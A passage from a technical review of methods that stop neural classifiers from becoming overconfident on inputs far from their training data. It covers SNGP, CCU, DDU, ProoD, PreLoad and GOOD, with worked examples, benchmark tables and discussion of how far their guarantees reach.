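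If each correction changes by at most a fraction c of any change in its input, L blocks multiply distances by at least (1 − c)^L and at most (1 + c)^L. For c = 0.5 and ten blocks, these factors are about 0.001 and 58, so the guarantee is loose. It also requires the features to have as many dimensions as the input, whereas most image classifiers compress their input and lose information. Liu and colleagues therefore consider strict preservation of distances impossible in practice. They also think it is probably undesirable, because limiting the corrections too tightly pushes the network towards copying its input, which restricts what it can learn.

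*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, ranks SNGP among the strongest methods that use a single network. It reports that SNGP matches a deep ensemble in calibration and OOD detection with little more computation than one ordinary forward pass. It also notes that SNGP, as a single network, does not capture the disagreement between separate peaks of the posterior.

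SNGP's approximation also changes what happens at great distances. An exact Gaussian process with this kernel needs a calculation whose cost grows with the cube of the number of training examples. SNGP instead uses a finite set of random cosine features,

√(2σ²/D) · cos(−w_j·h + b_j), for j = 1, …, D

where h is the vector of features from the network, and the w_j and b_j are random numbers that training leaves fixed. The output layer then applies a Laplace approximation to its weights on these cosines.

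A cosine never exceeds 1, so every mean logit stays within a fixed limit and the model meets aim (a), as the networks with bounded outputs do. But a cosine does not fade with distance, so the logits keep oscillating as h moves away from the training data, whereas those of the exact process would return to zero. The oscillations shrink as D grows, other things being equal, but with any finite D the confidence need not settle at 1/K.

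## Can a density model, a detector or an extra class remove it?

SNGP replaces the classifier's output layer, but a developer can instead keep an ordinary ReLU classifier and add a component that estimates whether an input resembles the training data. The classifier still becomes certain far from that data, but the added component can lower the final confidence in the original classes. Under mild conditions, three such methods, CCU, ProoD and PreLoad, are proven to reduce this confidence to an even split among the classes or lower at great distances. The proofs do not apply at ordinary distances, and all three methods rely on training images from outside the original dataset, as Outlier Exposure does.

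### Mixing in an even split

CCU and ProoD share one formula. Let q_k(x) be the classifier's softmax probability for class k, and let w(x) be an estimate of the probability that the input is familiar. The final probability of class k is

p_k(x) = w(x)·q_k(x) + (1 − w(x))/K

If a ten-class classifier assigns probability 1 to a class, the final confidence is 0.91 when w is 0.9, 0.55 when w is 0.5 and 0.19 when w is 0.1. The order of the classes never changes, so adding w to a trained classifier doesn't reduce its accuracy. As w approaches 0, every probability approaches 1/K, whatever the classifier's original confidence. A developer can therefore meet aim (b) with any w that provably falls to zero with distance from the training data.

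### Comparing two densities

CCU (Certified Certain Uncertainty), the method of Meinke and Hein, estimates two probability densities over the inputs, p_in for familiar images and p_out for foreign ones. It then sets

w(x) = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + λ·p_out(x))

where λ is the assumed ratio of foreign to familiar inputs, which they set to 1. Each density is a mixture of 100 Gaussians, each with its own centre and width. Meinke and Hein considered more powerful density models, such as the ones behind image generators, but found no direct way to control their values far from the data. A Gaussian's value at any distance follows from its formula.

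Far from all the centres, the widest Gaussian has the highest density, because its tail falls most slowly. The proof therefore requires every foreign Gaussian to be wider than every familiar one. After each training step, Meinke and Hein raise any foreign width that is less than twice the largest familiar width.

Suppose the input is a single number x, and the densities of familiar inputs (p_in) and unfamiliar inputs (p_out) are Gaussians centred on zero with standard deviations 1 and 2. The ratio p_in/p_out is then 2·exp(−3x²/8). With ten classes and a classifier that is certain everywhere, the confidence falls as follows. The last column shows the confidence with the two standard deviations swapped.

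| x | w(x) | Confidence | Confidence with widths swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.579 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.309 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 0.100 | 0.9998 |

Equal widths would not be enough either. If both widths are 1 and the foreign centre is at x = 1, the ratio is exp(0.5 − x), which grows without limit as x becomes more negative.

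Confidence at the centre is as low as 0.70 only in low dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, the same two Gaussians put typical familiar inputs about 55 units from the centre, where w is practically 1. It stays practically 1 out to 75 units and is practically 0 at 76. In this idealised case, the network therefore stays confident on familiar images, but also on any unfamiliar image within 75 units of the centre.

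### How far is far enough

Unlike the 2019 theorem, CCU's theorem gives an explicit distance. For a given input, let x* be the nearest training example, μ the nearest familiar centre (measured in units of its width σ), and ν the centre of the foreign Gaussian with the highest density there, which has width θ and height β. Let A be the summed heights of the familiar Gaussians and Δ = θ²/σ² − 1. Every class probability is at most (1 + ε)/K if the distance from the input to x* is at least

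d(x*, μ) + d(μ, ν)·(2/Δ + 1/√Δ) + θ·√((2/Δ)·ln((K − 1)A/(ελβ)))

In the example, with a training point at zero and ε = 0.01, the first two terms are zero and the third is 4.47. The confidence at x = 4.47 is 0.101. The published formula omits the factor of 2 under the square root and would give 3.16, where the confidence is still 0.14. This error doesn't affect the limit or the certificates described below, which come from a separate bound.

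If the widths are nearly equal, Δ is close to zero and the guarantee holds only at much greater distances. For widths of 1 and 1.01, the required distance would be 26 instead of 4.47. Keeping the foreign widths at least twice as large ensures that Δ is at least 3.

### Certified balls and attacks

Meinke and Hein also bound the confidence over a ball of inputs. An input within radius R of a point is at most R closer than that point to each familiar centre and at most R farther from each foreign one. Putting these distances into the two densities gives an upper bound on the ratio p_in/p_out, and so on the confidence. For a ball of radius 1 around x = 6 in the example, the bound is 0.103, while the true maximum is 0.1002.

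They took 200 images of uniform noise and found the largest ball around each in which CCU's confidence is guaranteed to stay below 1.1 times 1/K. They then searched each ball for the image that made a given network most confident, taking 500 gradient steps from each of 50 starting points. An attack succeeded if the image scored higher than the median familiar image. The table's last column shows performance on ordinary images without an attack. All figures are percentages.

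| Method | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, CIFAR-100 | AUROC of the CIFAR-10 network on CIFAR-100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100 | 100 | 87.3 |
| Deep ensemble | 100 | 100 | 88.2 |
| Outlier Exposure | 100 | 100 | 95.3 |
| ACET | 0 | 3.5 | 86.9 |
| CCU | 0 | 0 | 94.2 |

The test favours CCU, because Meinke and Hein chose the balls for which CCU has a guarantee. It still reveals a weakness in the other methods, because none of the balls contained a training or test image, so confidence should be low throughout them. Outlier Exposure had an AUROC of 98.8% on unaltered uniform noise and 0% after the attack.

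The ACET network in the table was trained on altered web images. A version trained on altered noise, as in the original paper, did much worse, with attack success rates of 64.5% and 96.5%. Its training neighbourhoods limited the change to each pixel value, and they overlap little with the balls used for CCU.

CCU gave 529 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images a confidence below 0.11, so a system with almost any threshold would reject these familiar images. On ordinary unfamiliar images, it did about as well as Outlier Exposure. Meinke and colleagues later judged the Gaussian mixtures that CCU uses too weak to model complex images, which leaves CCU without a useful guarantee close to the data.

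### A Gaussian for each class

Density models work better on a network's features than on raw pixels. DDU, introduced in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), trains a classifier, then fits one Gaussian to the features of each class's training examples. The density of a new input is the sum of these Gaussians, weighted by how common each class is. If the density is below a threshold, DDU rejects the input. Otherwise it uses the classifier's softmax probabilities.

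DDU needs no out-of-distribution images. It leaves the softmax output unchanged, so a distant input still has a confidence near 1, and only the rejection rule protects against it. If at least one feature keeps growing along a ray, the density falls toward zero, so the system eventually rejects inputs along that ray at any threshold above zero.

Like SNGP, DDU counters feature collapse with spectral normalisation, which divides each layer's weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. This limits how much a layer can stretch distances, but the layer can still shrink them to zero. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) credits the normalisation with preventing collapse. *probly* (2026), a paper on a software library for uncertainty methods, more accurately credits the normalisation together with the network's residual connections.

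### Evidence that runs out

A Natural Posterior Network (NatPN), introduced in *Natural Posterior Network* (2021), also estimates a density over features, but it uses the density to compute its prediction. *PRESCRIBE* sets out the update rule. The network treats its prediction as if it were based on n observations, where n is proportional to the density, and combines it with a prior that counts as n₀ observations.

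For a classifier whose prior is an even split, the rule becomes

p_k = (n·q_k + n₀/K) / (n + n₀)

This is the mixing formula again, with w = n/(n + n₀). If n₀ is 1 and a ten-class network gives one class probability 1, the mixed confidence is 0.991 when n is 99 and 0.109 when n is 0.01.

The NatPN theorem assumes that the rows of the feature network's matrix V are linearly independent. In a layer that ends in ReLUs, a single inactive unit violates this assumption because its row is zero. The proof needs only one feature that keeps growing. However, the theorem does not specify how far from the training data the density falls. It covers any density with bounded derivatives, including a normalising flow (a flexible density model built from invertible transformations), and such a density could stay high over a large region before it falls.

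*PRESCRIBE* applies the idea to predicting how gene activity in a cell changes when a researcher alters a gene. When the evidence is low, its prediction reverts to the state of an untreated cell. A confident prediction of no effect looks much the same, so the model also outputs the evidence. Classifiers have a similar ambiguity, because equal probabilities for all classes can mean that the input is unfamiliar or that a familiar input could belong to any of them. Reporting w alongside the probabilities distinguishes the two cases.

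In tests on pairs of altered genes, the model's confidence fell as the number of genes missing from the training data rose from zero to two. Discarding the least confident 10% of predictions improved accuracy, but discarding a random 10% did not. These results don't test the theorem, though, because the model's input for an unfamiliar gene is another vector from a pretrained gene model, not a familiar vector multiplied by 10,000.

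### A detector with negative weights

ProoD, by Meinke and colleagues, computes w with a small separate ReLU network called the detector. The detector outputs a single score g(x), and

w(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g(x)))

If g rose along a ray, w would approach 1 and the classifier's overconfidence would return. ProoD prevents this by writing each weight in the detector's output layer as −exp(h), which keeps it negative. This is the same safeguard suggested earlier for the diamond network.

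Their Theorem 1 states that every class probability tends to 1/K along the ray through x if the detector's last hidden layer uses plain ReLUs and at least one of its units keeps growing along the ray. The proof again starts from the fact that the ray ends in one linear region:

1. In that region, the output of each unit in the last hidden layer is a straight-line function of the scale factor.
2. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so none of these lines can slope downwards.
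3. At least one of them slopes upwards, and its output weight is negative, so the score g falls without limit.
4. Therefore w tends to 0 and the final probabilities tend to an even split.

Leaky ReLUs would break step 2. Their outputs can fall without limit, and a negative weight would turn that fall into a rising score.

In the earlier two-class example, A's lead over B was 0.2x − 1. Suppose the detector's score is 6 − 0.3x for positive x.

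| x | Classifier alone | w(x) | Final confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.998 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 30 | 0.993 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.999999994 | 0.00000000004 | 0.50 |

The theorem does not cover rays along which every unit in the last hidden layer stops growing. If all these units are off, the score equals the output layer's offset, which is the highest familiarity score the detector can give. Even then w stays below 1, so aim (a) still holds. With an offset of 3 and ten classes, for example, the confidence cannot exceed 0.96.

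Such rays may be more likely in a trained detector than in one with random weights, because the detector can give familiar images a high score only by keeping these units low. Meinke and colleagues therefore searched for them. Starting from random points, they used gradient steps to find 100 directions in which the score stayed as high as possible, first at a distance of 100 from the origin and then at 1,000. When they scaled up each direction further, w still fell to zero in all 100. This is good evidence that such rays are rare in trained detectors, but it doesn't prove that there are none.

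### What ProoD certifies close to the data

ProoD's detector also guarantees a limit on confidence around individual foreign images. Meinke and colleagues let every pixel value vary by up to 0.01 and calculate how high the score could go using interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest possible values of each unit, layer by layer. If a unit computes 2a − 3b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.2, its output lies between 2(0.4) − 3(0.2) = 0.2 and 2(0.6) − 3(0.1) = 0.9. The highest possible score gives the highest possible w, and the final confidence cannot exceed w + (1 − w)/K for that w.

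During training, the detector's loss uses this worst-case score for foreign images and the ordinary score for familiar ones. Meinke and colleagues then freeze the detector and train the classifier with the Outlier Exposure penalty on the final probabilities. The table shows AUROCs for CIFAR-10, in percent. The guaranteed value is a lower bound on the AUROC under any alteration of the foreign images within the limit of 0.01.

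| Test images | Outlier Exposure | Outlier Exposure, attacked | ProoD | ProoD, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 91.1 | 0.9 | 89.8 | 46.1 |
| House numbers | 97.3 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 53.3 |
| Classrooms | 100.0 | 2.7 | 100.0 | 58.3 |
| Smooth noise | 99.9 | 1.5 | 99.9 | 38.2 |

ProoD matches Outlier Exposure on unaltered images and performs far better under attack, but its guaranteed values are weak, given that random scoring would give 50%. They are between 9% and 23% with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, and highest, up to 67%, for a network that sorts larger ImageNet photographs into nine groups of animals. Meinke and colleagues also report that no current method, including theirs, can guarantee a useful false positive rate under attack.

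Used alone, the detector has an AUROC of only 63% on CIFAR-100 images and 59% on smooth noise. The classifier's own training is therefore mainly responsible for detecting ordinary out-of-distribution images, and the detector helps mainly with adversarially perturbed inputs and inputs very far from the training data.

### Adding a "none of these" class

A classifier can also have an extra output for inputs that belong to none of its classes, trained on images from outside those classes. If the extra logit is an ordinary linear output, the classifier is a ReLU network with K + 1 classes, so the 2019 theorem still applies. The network's confidence in one class approaches 1 along almost every ray, and that class may not be the extra one.

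Rashid and colleagues change the extra logit so that it eventually overtakes the others. Their method, PreLoad (Producing Larger Logits away from Data), squares the features G₁, …, G_d of the last hidden layer:

z_{K+1} = v₁G₁² + … + v_dG_d² + b

Every v_j is positive, because training adjusts its logarithm. The logits of the original classes are still linear in the features, so they grow more slowly.

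Their Theorem 4 states that the probability of an original class can't tend to 1 along any ray. The published proof compares logits that both go to infinity without comparing their rates of growth, but completing the square fills the gap. Suppose class k has weights u_j and offset b_k. Each feature adds u_jG_j − v_jG_j² to the lead of class k over the extra class, and this is never more than u_j²/(4v_j). The whole lead is therefore at most

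B = u₁²/(4v₁) + … + u_d²/(4v_d) + b_k − b

and the confidence in class k is at most 1/(1 + exp(−B)) for every input, near or far. This holds for any kind of feature network, not only for ReLU networks.

For ReLU networks, Theorem 6 gives a stronger result: the extra class eventually has the largest logit along almost every ray. The theorem assumes that no two features have the same slope along the ray, which will often be false in practice because all inactive units have slope zero. But the proof needs only one feature that keeps growing, the same condition as in ProoD's theorem, because the square of that feature outgrows every linear logit. The result therefore holds much more widely than the stated assumption suggests.

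### When the extra class takes over

The bound B can be large, and the extra class may become the most probable only at a great distance. Suppose the network has one feature, equal to the distance t, and the logits are t for class A, 0 for class B and 0.01t² for the extra class.

| t | Probability of A | Probability of "none of these" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 |
| 50 | 0.99999999999 | 0.00000000001 |
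| 90 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 110 | 0.00002 | 0.99998 |

The two logits cross only at t = 100. Until shortly before that, the network is as overconfident as one without the extra class. In this example B is 25, so the guaranteed limit on confidence differs from 1 by about one part in 70 billion. The crossing is at t = 1/v, so a larger weight v brings it closer. Training on foreign images tends to raise v, because the extra class must have the largest logit on those images, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a minimum value for v.

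### Tests at a scale of 10,000

Rashid and colleagues tested two kinds of far-away input: uniform noise multiplied by 10,000, and ordinary noise moved 10,000 units in a random direction. They also used six sets of ordinary OOD inputs, two of which were unscaled noise. The table shows the average FPR95, in percent, over five runs for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Scaled noise | Noise moved in a random direction | Ordinary OOD inputs |
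|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100 | 99.7 | 51.1 |
| Outlier Exposure | 100 | 100 | 11.7 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 100 | 100 | 15.6 |
| Linear "none of these" class | 20 | 40 | 5.7 |
| DDU | 0 | 0 | 38.0 |
| PreLoad | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |

PreLoad and DDU also had an FPR95 of 0% on both kinds of far-away input with the other four training sets. PreLoad's extra class evidently dominated the prediction at this distance, but the test doesn't show how much closer to the training data this began.

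The linear extra class seems to have either succeeded or failed completely in each run. One failure in five runs would give an average of 20% with a standard error of 20 points, and two failures would give 40% with the reported 24.5 points. For house numbers the average was 80%. Random differences between training runs therefore determined whether the extra class received the highest probability far from the training data.

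Energy-based fine-tuning uses the energy score described earlier, which is low when the logits are high. It penalizes familiar images with energy above one chosen limit and foreign images with energy below another. The fine-tuned CIFAR-10 network had an AUROC of 0.0% on both kinds of far-away input, so every far-away input scored as more familiar than the real photographs. This confirms the earlier calculation that energy falls without limit wherever the largest logit rises. On scaled noise, the fine-tuned network for pictures of clothing had an AUROC of 62%, which fits the prediction that failure depends on the direction.

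DDU's average on ordinary inputs covers widely varying results. Its FPR95 was 0% on uniform noise but 71% on CIFAR-100 photographs, compared with 59% for the ordinary network. The comparison may be unfair to DDU. Its accuracy is identical to the ordinary network's on all five collections, which suggests that Rashid and colleagues fitted the Gaussians to that network, without spectral normalisation. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* reports that the full method performs as well as a deep ensemble.

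PreLoad also works much better on some unfamiliar images than on others. Its FPR95 for the CIFAR-10 network was 0.4% on house numbers but 27% on CIFAR-100 photographs. A CIFAR-100 network with PreLoad accepted 80.5% of CIFAR-10 photographs, slightly more than the ordinary network's 79.2%. The squared features therefore determine the network's behaviour far from the training data but do not help it detect a new kind of object in a familiar kind of photograph.

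### Where the certainty goes

ProoD and PreLoad redirect the network's certainty to "none of the known classes", but the growth that causes overconfidence continues. ProoD's detector is itself a ReLU classifier with two classes, familiar and foreign, so by the 2019 theorem its confidence tends to 1 along almost every ray. The negative weights only ensure that the winning class is "foreign". In PreLoad, the probability of the extra class tends to 1.

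PreLoad therefore meets aim (b) only in a modified sense, because the original classes get probabilities near 0 instead of 1/K. A developer can bring them near 1/K by dividing the extra class's probability equally among the K classes, which gives the mixing formula with w = 1 − p_{K+1}. But dropping the extra class and rescaling the other probabilities to add up to 1 brings back all of the original overconfidence.

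"None of these" is the right answer for noise multiplied by 10,000, but it can be wrong for a genuine extreme measurement, such as a laboratory value far above any in the training data that makes the diagnosis obvious. The system would reject that patient's record as confidently as it rejects noise. In the hospital example, the mistake takes up a doctor's time, which is usually acceptable, but a system with nobody to refer cases to would need a different fallback.

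### What each method costs

The four methods tested on CIFAR-100 differ most in what they add and how much accuracy they lose. Accuracy is in percent, and the ordinary network from the same paper is listed first.

| Method | Foreign training images | Added part | Settings to choose | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCU | Yes | 200 Gaussians over the pixels | λ, number of Gaussians, measure of distance | 76.7 → 74.1 |
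| ProoD | Yes | Five-layer detector | Shift of the detector's offset | 77.4 → 77.2 |
| PreLoad | Yes | One extra logit | Learning rate, weight decay, weight of the foreign images | 77.3 → 71.9 |
| DDU | No | One Gaussian per class | Rejection threshold, spectral normalisation | 77.3 → 77.3 |

PreLoad loses much less accuracy if a developer adds it to a trained network and trains for a few more rounds. Accuracy is then 76.8%, but the average FPR95 on ordinary OOD inputs rises from 25.9% to 39.5%. Rashid and colleagues tuned PreLoad in batches of 50 training runs and left most of the competing methods at standard settings, which may have favored PreLoad somewhat.

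ProoD keeps its accuracy but takes more computing. Training the CIFAR detector took about 16 hours on one graphics card, compared with a little over four hours for the classifier. Raising the offset shift restores confidence on familiar images but weakens the certificates. A developer can also add a detector without retraining an existing classifier, but the certificates are weaker. On photographs of flowers, the animal classifier's guaranteed AUROC was 50.1% this way and 57.5% with the usual training.

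DDU leaves accuracy unchanged in the version without spectral normalisation. For the full method, *Improving Deep Learning Model Calibration for Cardiac Applications using Deterministic Uncertainty Networks* (2024) lists two settings to tune: the strength of the normalisation and the momentum of the training algorithm.

The need for training images from outside the task is the drawback that is hardest to estimate in advance. CCU used 80 Million Tiny Images, which is no longer available. Meinke and colleagues avoided it because of its offensive labels and trained ProoD on OpenImages instead. With OpenImages, every method they tested had trouble separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

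The guarantees of ProoD and PreLoad far from the training data don't depend on this choice. The signs of the weights and the use of squared features are set before training starts, so a badly chosen collection doesn't change the limit as long as some feature keeps growing.

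## What do guarantees at great distance leave unsolved for real inputs?

Every pixel value in a digital photograph lies between 0 and 1, so no photograph is as far from the training data as the guarantees of CCU, ProoD and PreLoad require. Dates, laboratory values and many other measurements have no such upper limit, so behaviour at great distance matters for them. For photographs, the open problem is aim (c), low confidence on unfamiliar inputs at ordinary distances. Error rates on such inputs remain high, and under some conditions no method can succeed.

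### Inputs with and without a ceiling

Because pixel values in photographs have a maximum, the 2019 theorem does not explain why ordinary networks are often overconfident on valid pictures, such as the fooling images.

An image system can also defend against far-away inputs more simply than any method so far, by rejecting any input with a value outside the range 0 to 1. This check needs no training, catches noise multiplied by 10,000, and never rejects a real photograph.

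Range checks work less well for tables of measurements, because the permitted range usually has to come from the training data. Suppose a table holds 100 unrelated measurements for each of 1,000 patients. In any one column, a new patient has a 2 in 1,001 chance of setting a new highest or lowest value. Across all 100 columns, a system that rejected every patient with a value outside the known range would reject about 18% of ordinary patients, most of whom exceed it only slightly. Developers often rescale each column by its average and spread in the training data, but this is a fixed affine map, so a value in the wrong unit stays just as extreme relative to the training data.

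The check is useless for dates, because a model trained on data up to 2008 receives a new largest value every day it stays in use, even when there is no faulty sensor or typing error. In reinforcement learning, the growing value estimates described earlier also feed back into training. Each estimate of future reward becomes part of the training target for the step before, so an estimate that extrapolates too high can raise others.

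### The Alzheimer's study

Hoffmann and Klein extended the theorem to the case where only some inputs grow, and tested how forecasts of Alzheimer's disease change as the date input grows. Their classifier takes a date and a brain scan that other networks have compressed to 64 numbers, and sorts patients into three groups: normal, mildly impaired and Alzheimer's.

The training data were 942 observations of 242 people from 2005 to 2008. The late tests used people who had taken part in that first phase, with 92 observations of 42 people from 2016 to 2022 and 11 observations of 11 people from 2023 to 2025. One network received only the current scan and date. A second, the "meta-learner", also received the patient's earlier scans and disease scores. An additional network used this history to compute the meta-learner's last-layer weights. Hoffmann and Klein tested both networks with and without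 last-layer Laplace.

The table gives the expected calibration error, where 0 is ideal, and the log loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the predicted probability of the true class. Assigning equal probability to each of three classes gives a log loss of 1.10.

| Network | Calibration error, 2005–2008 | 2016–2022 | 2023–2025 | Log loss, 2016–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
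| Scan and date only | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 1.51 | 1.67 |
| The same with Laplace | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| With patient history | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| The same with Laplace | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The first network was well calibrated within its training years but badly overconfident on scans from eight or more years later. The Laplace approximation helped, as the theory predicts, but using the patient's history helped more. Hoffmann and Klein chose the prior variance partly with data from outside the training years, which may make the Laplace versions look slightly better than they are. The late scans also needed extra processing, so they differed from the training scans in more than date.

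A further simulation used artificial scans of a disease that causes brain lesions, with ten levels of severity. The training window covered about 14 months, and the tests outside it reached up to four and a half years to either side. Accuracy fell from 78% inside the window to 14% outside it. Outside the window, the calibration error was 0.64 for the ordinary meta-learner and 0.39 with a Laplace approximation.

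Hoffmann and Klein conclude that networks already reach the limiting behaviour a few years beyond their data. Their averages support only a weaker claim, that the networks were seriously overconfident at realistic horizons but on average still well short of certainty. The calibration error is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so average confidence in the simulation was at most 0.14 + 0.64 = 0.78. On the real patients, each wrong prediction made with 99% confidence would add at least 4.6 to the total log loss. Since the average loss was 1.51, at most a third of the predictions could have been wrong with that much confidence.

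### Distance in pixels and distance in meaning

A rule that lowers confidence with distance from the training images can penalise a harmless change to a photograph more than one that alters what it shows. Brightening a CIFAR-10 training image of a cat by 0.1 in every value moves it a Euclidean distance of 5.5, but it still shows a cat. Changing every value in an 8-by-8 patch by 0.3 moves the image only 4.2, yet could be enough to turn the cat's face into a fox's.

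Measuring distance between a network's features avoids some of this but suffers from feature collapse, in which unfamiliar inputs get nearly the same features as familiar ones. A feature that separates cats from foxes does not lower the training loss of a classifier for cats, dogs and birds, so the network may never compute it. If it doesn't, no last-layer method can tell a fox from a cat. This may be why DDU accepted most of the CIFAR-100 photographs even though it rejected all the far-away noise.

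Recent measurements suggest that the collapse is only partial. *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compared 18 detection methods on ImageNet classifiers. With a 50-layer residual network, every method did worse on near-OOD images than on far-OOD ones. The best AUROC was 78.2% for near-OOD and 95.7% for far-OOD. Shin and Kim attribute the gap to near-OOD images activating the features of their predicted class much as real members of that class do.

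To find the differences that remain, they then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each feature vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. For each class, they kept the 16 most active directions and measured how unusual an input's position along them was, given the spread of that class. Adding this measure at half weight to an existing score raised the near-OOD AUROC in all 126 combinations of method and network. Using 16 random directions instead brought no gain. The features therefore still reflect some of the difference, in directions specific to each class.

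The trace is faint, though. On the three networks for which Shin and Kim report full results, near-OOD FPR95 stayed above 60% with every method, even after the addition.

### What the detector does not know

Rozumnyi and colleagues, who collected the 655 foreign photographs from ImageNet's validation set, also compared them with earlier test sets. The table shows the FPR95, in percent, for a strong transformer classifier with the best of 21 detection methods for each set.

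| Foreign images | Lowest FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2 |
| NINCO (hand-checked near-OOD images) | 16.9 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8 |
| SSB-hard | 33.1 |
| Foreign images within ImageNet | 65.0 |

The last set is an extreme case because it contains only pictures that people had already mistaken for one of ImageNet's classes. But those pictures make up 1.3% of the validation set, so such mistakes are not especially rare. Because the set has only 655 images, its FPR95 is uncertain by up to four percentage points, but the gaps in the table are much larger.

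Test sets can also mislead in the other direction. *ClusterMine* (2025), a paper on a method that collects concepts from text, estimates that about 60% of the Places test set overlaps in meaning with ImageNet's classes. The MCM method had the highest AUROC of six methods on Places and the lowest on a cleaned version of NINCO, which has almost no overlap left. A method may therefore score well on Places partly by rejecting familiar things. The *ClusterMine* method reached 95.9% on the cleaned NINCO and 86.0% on SSB.

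MCM and *ClusterMine* use vision-language models, which turn pictures and phrases into vectors that a program can compare directly. One way to detect foreign images with such a model is to add the names of things outside the known classes. The score is then

(similarity to the known names) / (similarity to the known names + similarity to the added names)

where each term sums an exponentiated similarity over a list of names. The added names act like the "none of these" class of the previous section, with words in place of images.

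Rozumnyi and colleagues asked a language model to name 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class, which gave about 19,600 names. With this list, the FPR95 on their photographs averaged 58.6% across eight vision-language models. When they supplied the true names of the foreign objects instead, the average fell to 13.8%, and the best model reached 6.0%.

A detector cannot obtain those names in practice, but the experiment shows that it fails because its list lacks the right alternative, not because the models' features cannot distinguish a Denison barb from an electric ray. This does not rule out feature collapse in ordinary classifiers, since vision-language models learn from captions that name far more than 1,000 kinds of thing.

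### Guarantees close to foreign images

A guarantee at ordinary distances is possible for small neighbourhoods. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) introduced guaranteed out-of-distribution detection (GOOD, unrelated to the outlier generator of the same name). GOOD applies interval bound propagation to the whole classifier. ProoD later used the same technique for its separate detector.

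If every pixel value of a foreign image can vary by up to ε, this gives an upper bound U_kl on the lead of each class k over each class l. The confidence anywhere in the neighbourhood is then at most the largest value, over all classes k, of

1 / (exp(−U_k1) + … + exp(−U_kK))

where U_kk is zero. With ten classes and no lead above 0.5, for example, the confidence cannot exceed 0.155.

For a normally trained network, the intervals widen so much from layer to layer that the bound is useless. GOOD therefore lowers the bound during training. If U is the largest of the U_kl for a foreign image, the penalty is log(U²/2 + 1). The logarithm keeps the very large bounds early in training from overwhelming the ordinary loss.

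The next table shows the results, in percent, for CIFAR-10 networks with CIFAR-100 photographs as the foreign images and ε = 0.01. "GOOD, 80%" applies the worst-case penalty only to the 80% of each batch's foreign images that are easiest to certify.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | AUROC under attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1 | 84.3 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Outlier Exposure | 90.7 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 0.0 |
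| ACET | 89.3 | 90.7 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| GOOD, 80% | 90.1 | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| GOOD, 100% | 90.1 | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

The guarantee did not reduce accuracy here, and it reduced accuracy on handwritten digits by 0.7 percentage points. Networks with certified protection around familiar images lose far more accuracy, because they must predict the correct class throughout the neighbourhood of each image. The comparison does not measure how much accuracy, if any, was lost by using plain convolutional networks. An ordinary residual network in an earlier section reached 94% on CIFAR-10.

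On CIFAR-10, full GOOD was worse than ordinary training at detecting unaltered outlier images, with an AUROC of 70.0%. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute this to the web images they used as outliers, some of which show CIFAR-10 classes. Training the network to have low confidence on all images close to a cat labelled as an outlier also lowers its confidence on CIFAR-10's own cats.

GOOD did much better on easier tasks. Its house-number classifier had a guaranteed AUROC of 98.1% on CIFAR-10 photographs, with ε = 0.03. Its digit classifier, which had never trained on letters, averaged 27% confidence on them, compared with 91.5% after ordinary training.

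These neighbourhoods are tiny. With ε = 0.01, every point in one is within 0.55 units of its centre, while two valid images can be 55 units apart. A developer can compute the bound for any new image, but low bounds for the training outliers do not guarantee a low bound for other unfamiliar images.

### When no method can succeed

Some of the letters in that test look exactly like digits. When a handwritten l is identical to a handwritten 1, no classifier can accept every 1 and reject every l. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies what such overlaps imply.

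In their framework, a detection problem consists of a distribution of familiar inputs, a distribution of foreign inputs, and the share α of foreign inputs among those the system receives. The algorithm is trained only on familiar inputs. Detection is learnable for a set of problems if a single algorithm approaches the lowest achievable error on each of them, at a common rate, as the number of training examples grows.

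Overlap rules this out because the best decision depends on α, which familiar examples never reveal. Take the extreme case in which the two distributions are identical, and suppose a rule accepts a share p of all inputs. Its error is

(1 − α)(1 − p) + αp

Suppose familiar and foreign inputs overlap completely. If 10% of the inputs are foreign, the best rule accepts everything and errs 10% of the time. If 90% are foreign, the best rule rejects everything and again errs 10% of the time. The learner has to choose one acceptance rate for both cases. Accepting all inputs gives an error of 90% in the second case, and accepting half of them at random gives 50% in both. Additional examples of familiar inputs do not help. Fang and colleagues prove that partial overlap has the same effect if, for each kind of input taken alone, some available rule makes the error as small as desired.

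Detection may not be learnable even when familiar and foreign inputs do not overlap. An input between two familiar examples could also be familiar, or it could be the only place where foreign inputs occur. For detectors built from fully connected ReLU networks, some architecture makes detection learnable for all problems without overlap if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite (Theorem 10).

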